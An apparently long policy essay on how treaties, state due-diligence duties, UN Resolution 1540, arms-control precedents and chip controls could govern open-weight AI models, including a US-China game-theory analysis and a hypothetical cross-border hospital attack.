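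Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks governments should use the laws they already have. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a world agreement would take years to negotiate, while the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end reckless behaviour. He is probably right about companies with staff and revenue in Europe or America, but a Chinese laboratory with neither could ignore the threat and keep publishing weights that Europeans can download.

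### Treaties that begin at a threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that set requirements for every model above a measurable threshold, and recommends one of its own. A developer that wanted to train a model with more than a set amount of compute would have to accept audits of the model, its security against theft and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

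Such a rule applies before anyone knows whether the developer will publish the weights, so it covers open models without naming them. A pause ordered after publication would only stop work on the next version.

The proposals set very different thresholds for training compute. Scholefield and colleagues found drafts with thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, whereas national laws and bills have mostly used 10^25 or 10^26. Some drafts set more than one threshold. In one by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25, a figure that the leading developers passed long ago. A joint laboratory would largely rule out the open release of frontier models, because no company would have the weights to publish.

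The choice of threshold also determines how many people who modify open models would have duties under the treaty. If a developer publishes a model that took 10^25 operations to train, and a small company fine-tunes it with a thousandth as many (10^22), the company is over the lowest threshold but far below the others. The lowest threshold would therefore require inspectors to deal with many small firms and university groups. Under any of the others, someone could make a dangerous published model more dangerous without telling anybody. A treaty could instead add the original training to the modifier's total, but then even a trivial change to a large model would trigger an audit.

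Compute thresholds also go out of date as developers find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 10^23 in a little over four years. The drafts allow for this. One by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a review every couple of months. Lowering the threshold keeps dangerous models covered, but each reduction also brings in more developers.

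A fixed compute threshold favours open-weight developers because most of them are reproducing abilities that another developer reached first. They can learn from published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, so they need less compute than the first developer did. A threshold that reliably covers the first model with a dangerous skill could therefore miss an open model that matches it six months later.

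Basing the duties on tested capabilities would avoid this, but the tests are not very reliable. Scholefield and colleagues cite AI risk researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions without being able to guide a beginner through making a weapon. With open models, even the safety of a model that fails is less certain, because the result applies only to the version tested and anyone with the weights can train it further. The treaty would need to require testers to fine-tune models for harm before testing them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

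Miotti and Wasil would go further and require developers to prove that a model is safe. This would be hard for any developer and nearly impossible for one that wanted to publish the weights, because it would have to show that no later modification could make the model dangerous. AISI has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty that required this proof would in practice ban open release above the threshold, and its supporters should probably argue for that ban explicitly.

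### An inspection agency

Støre compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is popular, but states have verified each other's compliance in several ways. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to identify them. The database contains 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015.

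In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many countries used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that mutual visits are manageable for two governments but hardly for a hundred, and that a neutral inspector's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate.

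The figures support this conclusion only moderately. Even among multilateral treaties, institutional inspectors were slightly less common than the alternatives. The 99 mechanisms also come from just 33 treaties, so a few treaties with many clauses could strongly influence the percentages. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other, which may be a stronger finding for AI. An agency can run cameras, seals and sensors all year, while a visiting delegation can inspect only during its visit.

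Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new body with three layers. The first would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud service use, along with information that companies volunteer. The second would consist of on-site inspections, including routine visits to the largest facilities. In the third, an anomaly in the data would automatically trigger a special inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. Under past treaties, states have tended not to demand such inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally.

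They also list reasons why AI is harder to inspect than weapons. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection procedures of the chemical weapons treaty have stayed largely the same since 1997.

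Open weights add another difficulty, because the monitoring network would detect very little after their release. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left the gate. Inspectors at an AI laboratory could watch a large training run and test the finished model, but its weights would leave by upload rather than by truck, perhaps in an hour or two. The dozen H200 chips needed to hold Kimi K3 draw roughly as much electricity as three or four kettles, too little to pick out in power-grid data. A cloud company might notice a customer renting them, but would not necessarily know what the customer was running.

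An agency would therefore be most useful for open models if its inspectors had the right to test a model before publication and the developer were required to wait for the result. The three-layer proposal includes neither feature, though both could fit into it. Even then, an agency like the IAEA could only find and report a violation, and its members would have to decide on and impose any penalty. If they took the case to the UN Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any action.

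### A bargain between the United States and China

Most notable models come from American and Chinese developers, so an agreement between those two countries alone would cover most of the field. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in frontier development is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) adds that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on development.

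Whether restraint is rational depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing alone. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The following payoffs are invented for illustration, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
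| **The US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, but if China races, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the choice depends on how much the United States trusts China to hold back. Let *p* be the probability that China does. The expected payoff to the United States is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

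If racing alone is instead worth 5, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the game in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Cooperation can survive if the two sides play repeatedly and each threatens to race forever once the other does. A side that cheats gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4), so the threat works if each side gives the next round at least a third of the weight of the present one. The threat fails if a government thinks the winner will dominate forever, because there would be no later round in which to punish cheating. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the two countries are in the race, presumably because neither can then count on winning.

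Neither game has a place for somebody who is not a state. Suppose that, while both governments hold back, there is a probability *r* that an outside group gets the dangerous capability anyway. Perhaps it improves an open model or obtains one from a third country. The two governments are then unprepared, and mutual restraint is worth only 1 to each of them instead of 4. On average it is worth 4 − 3*r*. If the other payoffs in the stag hunt stay the same, the United States should hold back only when

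*p* > 2 / (3(1 − *r*)).

With no outsider, the required trust is 67%, as before. If *r* is 20%, it rises to 83%. Once *r* reaches a third, even complete trust in China is not enough, and racing is the safer choice. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an outsider can break up a bargain between two states that trust each other fairly well.

Threats don't deter such an outsider. China can respond to American cheating by racing, but that prospect would not stop a ransomware gang with a copy of GLM-5.3. The gang may also cause a quarrel between the two governments. Officials in Washington might suspect Beijing after an attack with a Chinese open model, and Beijing might likewise suspect Washington if the model were American. A government that wanted to cheat quietly could also let a nominally private company publish a model that the state had promised not to develop.

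The size of *r* depends mostly on the two governments, because outsiders get their models from companies that are mostly American or Chinese. An agreement that limited frontier training but not release would do little to reduce *r*. If the frontier stood still, open developers would soon catch up, and everyone would then have the capabilities that had worried the two governments. An agreement that also covered release would make *r* much smaller, though developers in other countries might later fill the gap.

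A clause on release would also be unusually easy to check, because a company cannot publish weights secretly, whereas a government can hide a training run. Leaks would be the main exception. Limits on training would be more awkward to verify. If the Alva Myrdal Centre's data are a guide, two states would inspect each other, and each would have to admit the other's experts to its best laboratories. Unlike inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant, who could not take a missile away with them, these experts might manage to copy the weights.

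Martin and Kelly's argument is strongest for dangers that only a state or a very large company can create, such as a race for military advantage. It is weaker for cyberattack, where open models have already spread much of the capability. Agreement is also politically difficult. *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026) reports that the United States and China have both rejected calls to slow down. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that in September 2025 the United States rejected global governance of AI at the UN, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. The two countries have, however, agreed to keep talking about safety.

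### A halt on superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until researchers know how to make it safe. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has drafted an agreement to do this. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* shows that others also support some kind of halt.

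The MIRI team wants a coalition that includes the United States, China, and countries that control important parts of the chip supply, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Members would gather their AI chips into registered clusters, let others verify how the chips are used, and keep training runs and clusters within set limits. If waiting would be dangerous, the coalition's technical body could tighten those limits immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the governing council objected. Members with a credible suspicion about another country could demand an inspection within 24 hours.

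Members and their citizens also could not fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise help with banned research anywhere in the world. The team wants researchers to know they risk arrest if they move abroad to continue. To discourage defection, the coalition would interview researchers, place auditors inside some organisations, protect whistleblowers and pay former AI developers to work on safer projects.

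Countries that stay out would get no advanced chips or chip-making equipment, and members would block imports of their AI services. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost. If any country or group, member or not, credibly moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would begin with sanctions, move on to cyber operations and finally seize or disable the hardware. A country that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards.

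This is the only one of the six designs that directly bans publication, but the ban concerns research towards superintelligence and might not cover the weights of an ordinary model below the training limit. A ban on releasing models above the limit would be unnecessary, because nobody could lawfully train them. A halt that worked would also prevent stronger open models.

The agreement would do much less about existing open models than about new ones. The MIRI team answers that a country without many chips could not run today's best models at a competitive cost, and that its chips would wear out. This is a reasonable answer for a government that wants to serve millions of customers or train a successor model. But a criminal group needs far fewer chips, and running them costs little compared with a large ransom.

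Published weights also make the halt more vulnerable to countries outside it. The team accepts that research in those countries could eventually make training efficient enough for smaller clusters, but expects that a country with little compute would need many years to get there. Such a country would now start with a strong open model that can write code and help with experiments, so it may need less time than the team expects. The team also warns that the agreement gets harder with every year of delay, because hardware and methods improve. Each open release adds to this difficulty by giving countries outside the agreement a better starting point.

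The penalties suit large targets. A coalition can sanction a state or disable a data centre, but it cannot sensibly run cyber operations against several thousand people who have model weights on their disks, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The MIRI team's agreement is meant to prevent extinction, and it could succeed at that while ransomware got worse, so a government that signed it for protection against hackers would not get what it wanted.

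### Waiting for a crisis

Governments seem least likely to accept the agreements that would do the most to address future open models. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may be politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore.

The events of 2026 partly support this. Closed models hacked real organisations in July, and by November governments had issued both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) had asked for an international agreement on absolute limits by the end of 2026, but both texts are voluntary and neither comes close to that. The July incidents may have been too small to prompt such an agreement. A larger incident might also lead governments to blame each other and race harder.

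Open weights make it riskier to wait for a crisis, because an agreement written in response to a crisis with an open model could only cover the next one. But governments can prepare a treaty before a crisis and tighten it afterwards. They adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. The convention contained almost no firm duties, but it gave negotiators a forum, and they finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The institution that Stubb and Støre want could do the same for AI. If its members had already agreed on how to test a model and whom to call before its weights came out, a crisis with a closed model might leave them just enough time to prevent the same crisis with an open one.

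## Making each state answer for the actors on its territory

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only the states that join it. Germany has joined, and a German law applies the convention's rules to chemical companies there. Most treaties about private conduct work this way. Governments promise to ban some activities at home, require licences for others and prosecute people who break the rules, so private actors answer to their own country's regulators, police and courts.

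Premise 3 of the argument against agreements among states was that treaties bind only states, and states cannot police everyone who holds a copy of a model. The first point is not much of an objection if each state must answer for the actors on its territory. It is harder to say how much policing other countries can reasonably expect of a state, and whether it would reach the people who matter.

### Due diligence

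International law already has a standard, called due diligence, for what a government owes other countries when private people on its territory harm them. The basic idea is that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to violate the rights of other states, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter had done to farmland in the United States.

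The best-known formulation comes from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, whoever had laid them. UNIDIR draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know about the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. A danger coming from a state's territory does not prove that the state knew about it.

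Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, so a government can fulfil it even if the harm happens. Penelope Ridings is leading a study of the subject for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Her paper *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) explains that the effort required depends on the risk, the technology and the state's means. It also cites the ICJ's 2025 opinion on climate change, under which a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. By analogy, a government with no law on dangerous AI models might be in breach, while one with a sensible law that somebody evaded would not.

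UN expert groups have applied the idea to cyberattacks. According to UNIDIR, they agreed that once a state is aware of an attack from its territory, or another state has notified it of one in good faith, it should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and stop the attack. It need not monitor everything people do online. This fits open-weight models fairly well because a government would not have to find every copy of GLM-5.3. It would only have to respond when someone reports that a person on its territory is using one to break into a hospital's computers.

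This UN norm is voluntary, and governments disagree about whether international law requires the same thing. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, while several European governments say one exists. The International Law Commission may settle some of this disagreement, but slowly. Ridings's first report was not due before the General Assembly's legal committee until late October 2026, and a second is to follow.

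The condition about knowledge also takes effect very late. An attack has usually begun by the time another state reports it, but the best time to deal with an open model is before its release. In a debate on the first report, a member of the Commission proposed closer study of what a state "ought to have known". Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, suggests that better technology raises the standard. If a government's own institute had found that a model could write exploits, the government could hardly claim to be surprised when someone used it to write them. If only actual knowledge counted, governments would have a reason not to test models at all.

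Some lawyers think states already have duties before a model is released. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that international law "arguably" requires care over AI agents developed or deployed on a state's territory, including when non-state actors misuse them. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and derive a duty to regulate AI development from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against grave dangers without waiting for scientific certainty. However, their argument concerns human extinction, and they concede that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, so a government that wanted to permit open release could easily dispute it too.

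### Resolution 1540

The closest precedent for making every state control non-state actors is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004. Two months earlier, the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan had confessed to running a network that sold nuclear technology. Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that existing weapons treaties had different members and rules, which left gaps for private dealers. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so no country could avoid the duties by staying out.

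The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires states to give no support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help or finance those who try. They must guard the relevant materials and control their export.

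The 1540 Committee (2025), which oversees the resolution, counted 185 states that had reported on their laws and eight that never had. Thirty-nine had submitted voluntary plans for further work. But the committee cannot punish anyone, and its experts cannot approach a government without an invitation. The Stimson Center adds that countries disagree about which laws are "appropriate", the word used in the resolution, and that poorer countries struggle to keep up. A 2020 survey reached the official contacts of 105 states, but only 34 replied, and many were unsure what their job was. The Council suggested a technical guide for governments in 2011. The *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the first one, on export controls, as a recent milestone.

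It is hard to know how much the resolution has prevented. No terrorist group has used a nuclear weapon since 2004, but none had done so before. The clearest benefit is probably that prosecutors in many countries now have a law they can use to charge a smuggler before an attack.

The resolution applies to AI only in limited cases. Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that it does not account for intangible technology with both civilian and military uses. That seems right for general-purpose models, although the resolution does cover technology on governments' control lists, and a government could list a model that designs pathogens. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks.

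A new UN Security Council resolution on AI could impose duties on every country at once, which no treaty can do. It would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China or the other three permanent members. India complained in 2004 that the Council was making laws for the whole world. Many more countries might make the same complaint about a resolution on AI, which their schools and businesses use every day.

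### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines national law with international inspection. Each member state sets up a national authority, outlaws chemical weapons at home and collects declarations from industry. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas also used to make plastics, must declare it. International inspectors may also visit if the site makes more than 200 tonnes a year.

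These limits are sensible for an industry but far too high to catch a terrorist cell. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and released it on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing 13 people. The convention came into force two years later, but even if it had applied, routine inspections of declared factories would not have found a secret laboratory making a few kilograms. A national ban on sarin might have helped, because it would have given the police a reason to raid the cult's buildings before the attack. But a national ban works only where the government can enforce it. In 2015 and 2016, Islamic State used mustard gas on land it had taken from the Syrian and Iraqi governments.

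The Biological Weapons Convention also requires members to ban the weapons at home, but it has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff, and the outside world learned its extent only when two scientists defected. An expert group began studying possible inspections in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting plan in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets. The American ambassador also argued that a country breaking the treaty could still hide work in laboratories that did not have to be declared.

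Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification. States committed all the violations in their five case studies, so the studies are evidence that verification helps to catch governments, but weaker evidence that it helps to catch individuals. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people. He had lawful access to the bacteria, and an inspector checking the laboratory's declarations would probably have found them in order.

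The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful guide to handling the developers of open models but a poor guide to handling their users. A frontier developer is like a large chemical factory because its government knows about it, it is expensive to build, and inspectors can examine it. A user with a copy of the weights is more like the Aum cult's laboratory, but the cult had to buy ingredients and make its poison again for each attack, while the user can keep using the same copy.

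### Encryption and published weights

Encryption software is a closer technical match, because it too consists of files that people can copy for free. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not restrict books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the software.

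In 1999 appeal judges also ruled against the government, finding that source code was a form of speech and that the licensing system violated the Constitution. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government exempted most published encryption code from licensing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of AI misuse, cites export control of encryption as an example of how not to regulate.

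A few good programmers in any country could write strong encryption, so American controls could never have kept it from foreigners for long. Frontier models are very different, because nobody can build one at home. The history of encryption controls is a good guide to what happens after a model is published, but it makes control before publication look more hopeless than it is.

American export rules still generally do not apply to software or technology that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A company may therefore need a licence to send a file to a foreign customer, but not to publish the same file for anyone to download and share.

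The Biden administration kept this principle when it wrote the first export control on model weights, as part of the "diffusion rule" of January 2025. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since an enemy would have no reason to steal a model weaker than one it could download for free. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have loosened the control on closed models.

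People who modified a published model could also add 10^25 operations of training, or 10% of the original amount if that was higher, before the control applied. European law treats 10^25 operations as the mark of a very large model, so a company could have used that much training just to modify an open one.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it and began to repeal it. A treaty that required export controls on published weights would therefore commit the United States to a policy that neither administration wanted. It might also face a challenge under American free speech law, although the argument for protecting weights is weaker than the one for source code because no person wrote them and nobody can read them. Other governments do not have the same constitutional problem.

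### The nuclear comparison

Brookings, an American research institute, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run Track II talks (unofficial meetings between experts) on AI and national security since 2019. In a set of essays from the talks, participants from both countries asked whether their governments could cooperate against non-state actors who misuse AI.

One of the Chinese participants, Zheng Lefeng, looks to nuclear weapons for lessons. He thinks that three things kept them from terrorists:

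1. Strict controls made the critical materials and technology hard to get.
2. Export controls, security conventions and national duties made each government regulate the companies and people under its authority.
3. The major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

Zheng doubts that this system would work for AI, because entry costs are low, most uses are commercial, and models, computing power and data are widespread in civilian life. Counterterrorism officers, who are used to tracking materials, money and chains of command, would have little to track. He is right about people who use or modify models. But the top of the industry is much more centralised, as he also notes, so his second pillar, national responsibility, might apply to developers better than he suggests.

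The American participant Chan proposes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that the two countries adopt common safety guidelines, exchange information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up a hotline for emergencies. The guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for whichever country's models have the fewest restrictions.

Common guidelines would restrict closed models, but an attacker can remove the restrictions from an open model wherever it was made. Chan's proposal that the two sides share examples of malicious requests and the answers to them has the same kind of problem. A company like OpenAI can collect these examples from its own service, but nobody collects them when a model runs on a private computer. Cloud companies and online forums might supply some clues instead.

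The hotline would be as useful for open models as for closed ones. Chan gives the example of an attacker who makes an attack on one country look as if it came from the other. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed at their summit on 24 September 2026 to set up an AI hotline.

The other two contributors mainly discuss what success would require. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings warns that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. He expects efforts against illicit users to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose. Qi Haotian recommends starting with small, specific projects, such as safeguards on AI's answers to chemical and biological questions, and helping developing countries that cannot enforce much themselves. He does not want broad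 limits on the spread of AI because they would make it harder for poorer countries to catch up.

Zheng hopes that states will find it easier to cooperate because they would aim to restrict outsiders, not each other's AI development. With open weights, it is difficult to restrict outsiders without also restricting that development, because it means stopping a Chinese or American company from publishing a model that its government may see as a commercial success.

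### Which actors a government can reach

A government has much more power over some of these private actors than others.

| Actor | What its government can require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests and a licence before release | Capable developers in countries without such a rule |
| Modifier | No versions built for crime | Private or anonymous work |
| Host | Removal of banned files and records of who uploaded them | Foreign sites and direct file-sharing |
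| Cloud company | Checks on customers and suspension after a warning | Foreign providers and privately owned machines |
| User | No attacks or other criminal use | Police may not identify or reach the attacker |

The few dozen developers near the frontier are the easiest to regulate, because they have offices, staff and bank accounts. Governments would still have to agree on which tests a model must pass before release, but enforcing that standard would be ordinary regulatory work.

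People who modify models are more numerous, and most are harmless. Requiring a licence for every customised translation model would be absurd. It makes more sense to punish people who adapt a model for crime, and an existing treaty comes close to requiring this. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its roughly 80 parties to outlaw the distribution of programs "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, when the distributor intends that use. A general model like GLM-5.3 would not meet that description, but a version trained specifically to extort money from hospitals might. China and Russia are not parties to the convention.

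MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that, contrary to the common view, a country can enforce a ban on an open model through hosts and cloud companies. People would generally have to download the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, and American law can reach both. He compares dangerous models to guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments ban even though some criminals still get them. Ordinary companies would stay away from a model they could find only on criminal sites.

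MacCarthy thinks the real gap is offshore facilities and the developers and customers outside American jurisdiction, and that the way to close it is cooperation, especially with China. He also suggests making access to the American market conditional on safety tests, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply before publishing anything.

His argument is convincing for legitimate businesses and for models as large as Kimi K3, which most criminals could run only on rented chips. It is less convincing for models small enough to run at home. People can also share files without a large host, as they did with Meta's first Llama model after it leaked in 2023. A ban would also deprive defenders of useful models, as it would have deprived Hugging Face in July.

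Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, connects this kind of enforcement to due diligence. Cloud companies have no general due diligence duty under international law, but a state could fulfil its own duty by regulating them. The state might require them to identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity, and suspend specific customers when necessary. Luo would make the requirements depend on how severe and likely the harm is and how much control the company has, so a firm that rents out thousands of advanced chips would have to do more than one that hosts websites.

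Foreign hosts remain a serious weakness because an attacker needs only one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that countries with weak regulators can become sources of harm without meaning to. Suppose 20 countries have companies that might host a banned model, and each country has a 95% chance of getting it removed within a day. If they act independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If an agreement needed only two countries to stop their developers from releasing the model, and each had the same 95% chance of success, the chance that both succeed would be about 90%.

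Premise 3 is strongest for users. A state can punish an attack, but it cannot search every home for copies of a file that is usually harmless. A ban on possession might work for models with no legitimate purpose. The British government, for example, proposed in 2025 to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. A similar ban would be much harder to justify for a good programming assistant that is also good at hacking.

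### One model and four states

Suppose a company in state A publishes a model after it passes every test A's law requires. Three people in state B remove its safeguards and train it to break into hospital networks. They store the new version with a hosting company in state C, rent machines from the same company, and attack several hospitals in state D.

D's lawyers would first check whether the attack was legally the act of another state. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* explains that states answer for their own officials, for bodies that exercise government authority, and in some circumstances for private people acting on their behalf. If B's intelligence service had directed the three attackers, B would be responsible for the attack itself, but D would have to prove it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026)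 cites NotPetya, a 2017 attack that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Several governments blamed Russian military intelligence, yet no state has had to answer for it.

If the attackers acted alone, D has to ask what each government failed to do.

State C is in the best position to help quickly. Once D has sent it credible evidence, such as the addresses of the machines and the times of the attacks, C should have the company suspend the account and preserve its records. Before then C probably owed D nothing, because it had no duty to monitor the company's customers. C would not necessarily have to remove the model as well, because storing a file harms nobody by itself, though C's own law or a treaty could require removal.

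State B has to deal with the attackers. After D notifies it, B should investigate, try to stop them, and use whatever criminal law it has. If B is poor and has few cyber specialists, the standard is lower, though B would find it hard to defend refusing an offer of help from D. If B does nothing because the victims are foreigners, D has a strong complaint. It could demand that B act and pay compensation, provided that due diligence is binding law.

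State A probably owes the least under present rules. The attack did not come from its territory, and the release was lawful. D might argue that A should have foreseen the danger. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders, but they cover harm with physical causes, such as pollution, and it is doubtful that they apply to software. D's argument would be stronger if A's testers had warned that the model could be used to attack hospitals and A had allowed the release anyway. Even then, A could reply that the attackers would have used another model. A cannot recall the weights, but it could ask the developer to help D's investigators understand how the model works.

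D has responsibilities too. It must give the other governments enough evidence to act on, and it should have required its hospitals to fix serious known flaws. It cannot treat C as an enemy merely because the attack passed through a server there.

An agreement modelled on Resolution 1540 would make these duties much clearer. A would have to control dangerous releases, B would have to outlaw adapting models for attacks, and C would have to make cloud companies identify their customers. D could complain about a missing law before suffering an attack, without having to prove what another government knew. A government that had passed the laws and enforced them properly could show that it had done its part.

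If C had not joined the agreement, the members could still put pressure on C. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere are then more cautious about doing business with those countries. Members of an AI agreement could tell their companies not to supply cloud firms that refuse to check customers or respond to warnings. That might persuade C's hosting company to cooperate, but the three attackers would still have their copy of the model, and D would need B to arrest them.

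## Controlling computing hardware instead of models

The hospital attackers in the last example would keep their copy of the model, but they couldn't use it without a machine to run it on. Governments that cannot find model files could try to control computing hardware instead. Premise 4 of the argument against agreements among states is that states cannot control chips well enough for this to work.

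Chips attract regulators because officials can count them and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks in production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. The other main inputs to AI are data and algorithms, which people can copy as easily as weights.

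Researchers also have a fair idea of who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. They expect more work to identify many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

### Weights as encryption, chips as centrifuges

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for controlling chips instead of models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges". Export controls work reasonably well on centrifuges, which someone must build, ship and install, but they failed against encryption software.

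Gomes also thinks that restricting open models would make their users harder to see, because people who lost lawful access would turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or foreign providers. One piece of evidence is a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using banned public AI tools. This is weak evidence, because employees breaking a company's rules may not resemble people responding to a government restriction on weights. Chip smuggling is better documented. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. But that case also weakens the argument for Gomes's remedy, because the smugglers were evading a control on hardware.

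The remedy begins with three rules for chips that have suitable security features:

1. Every training run above a set amount of compute produces a signed record of how much computing it used and on which chips.
2. The most capable models run only on approved machines, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
3. Chips report regularly that they are complying, and lose some of their capabilities if they fail to report.

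The second rule restricts how people can deploy a model, although Gomes maintains that these rules do not. A model tied to approved machines is not open-weight in the ordinary sense, because people who download it cannot run it where they like. The proposal would end open release as it now exists for frontier models and leave smaller open models mostly unaffected.

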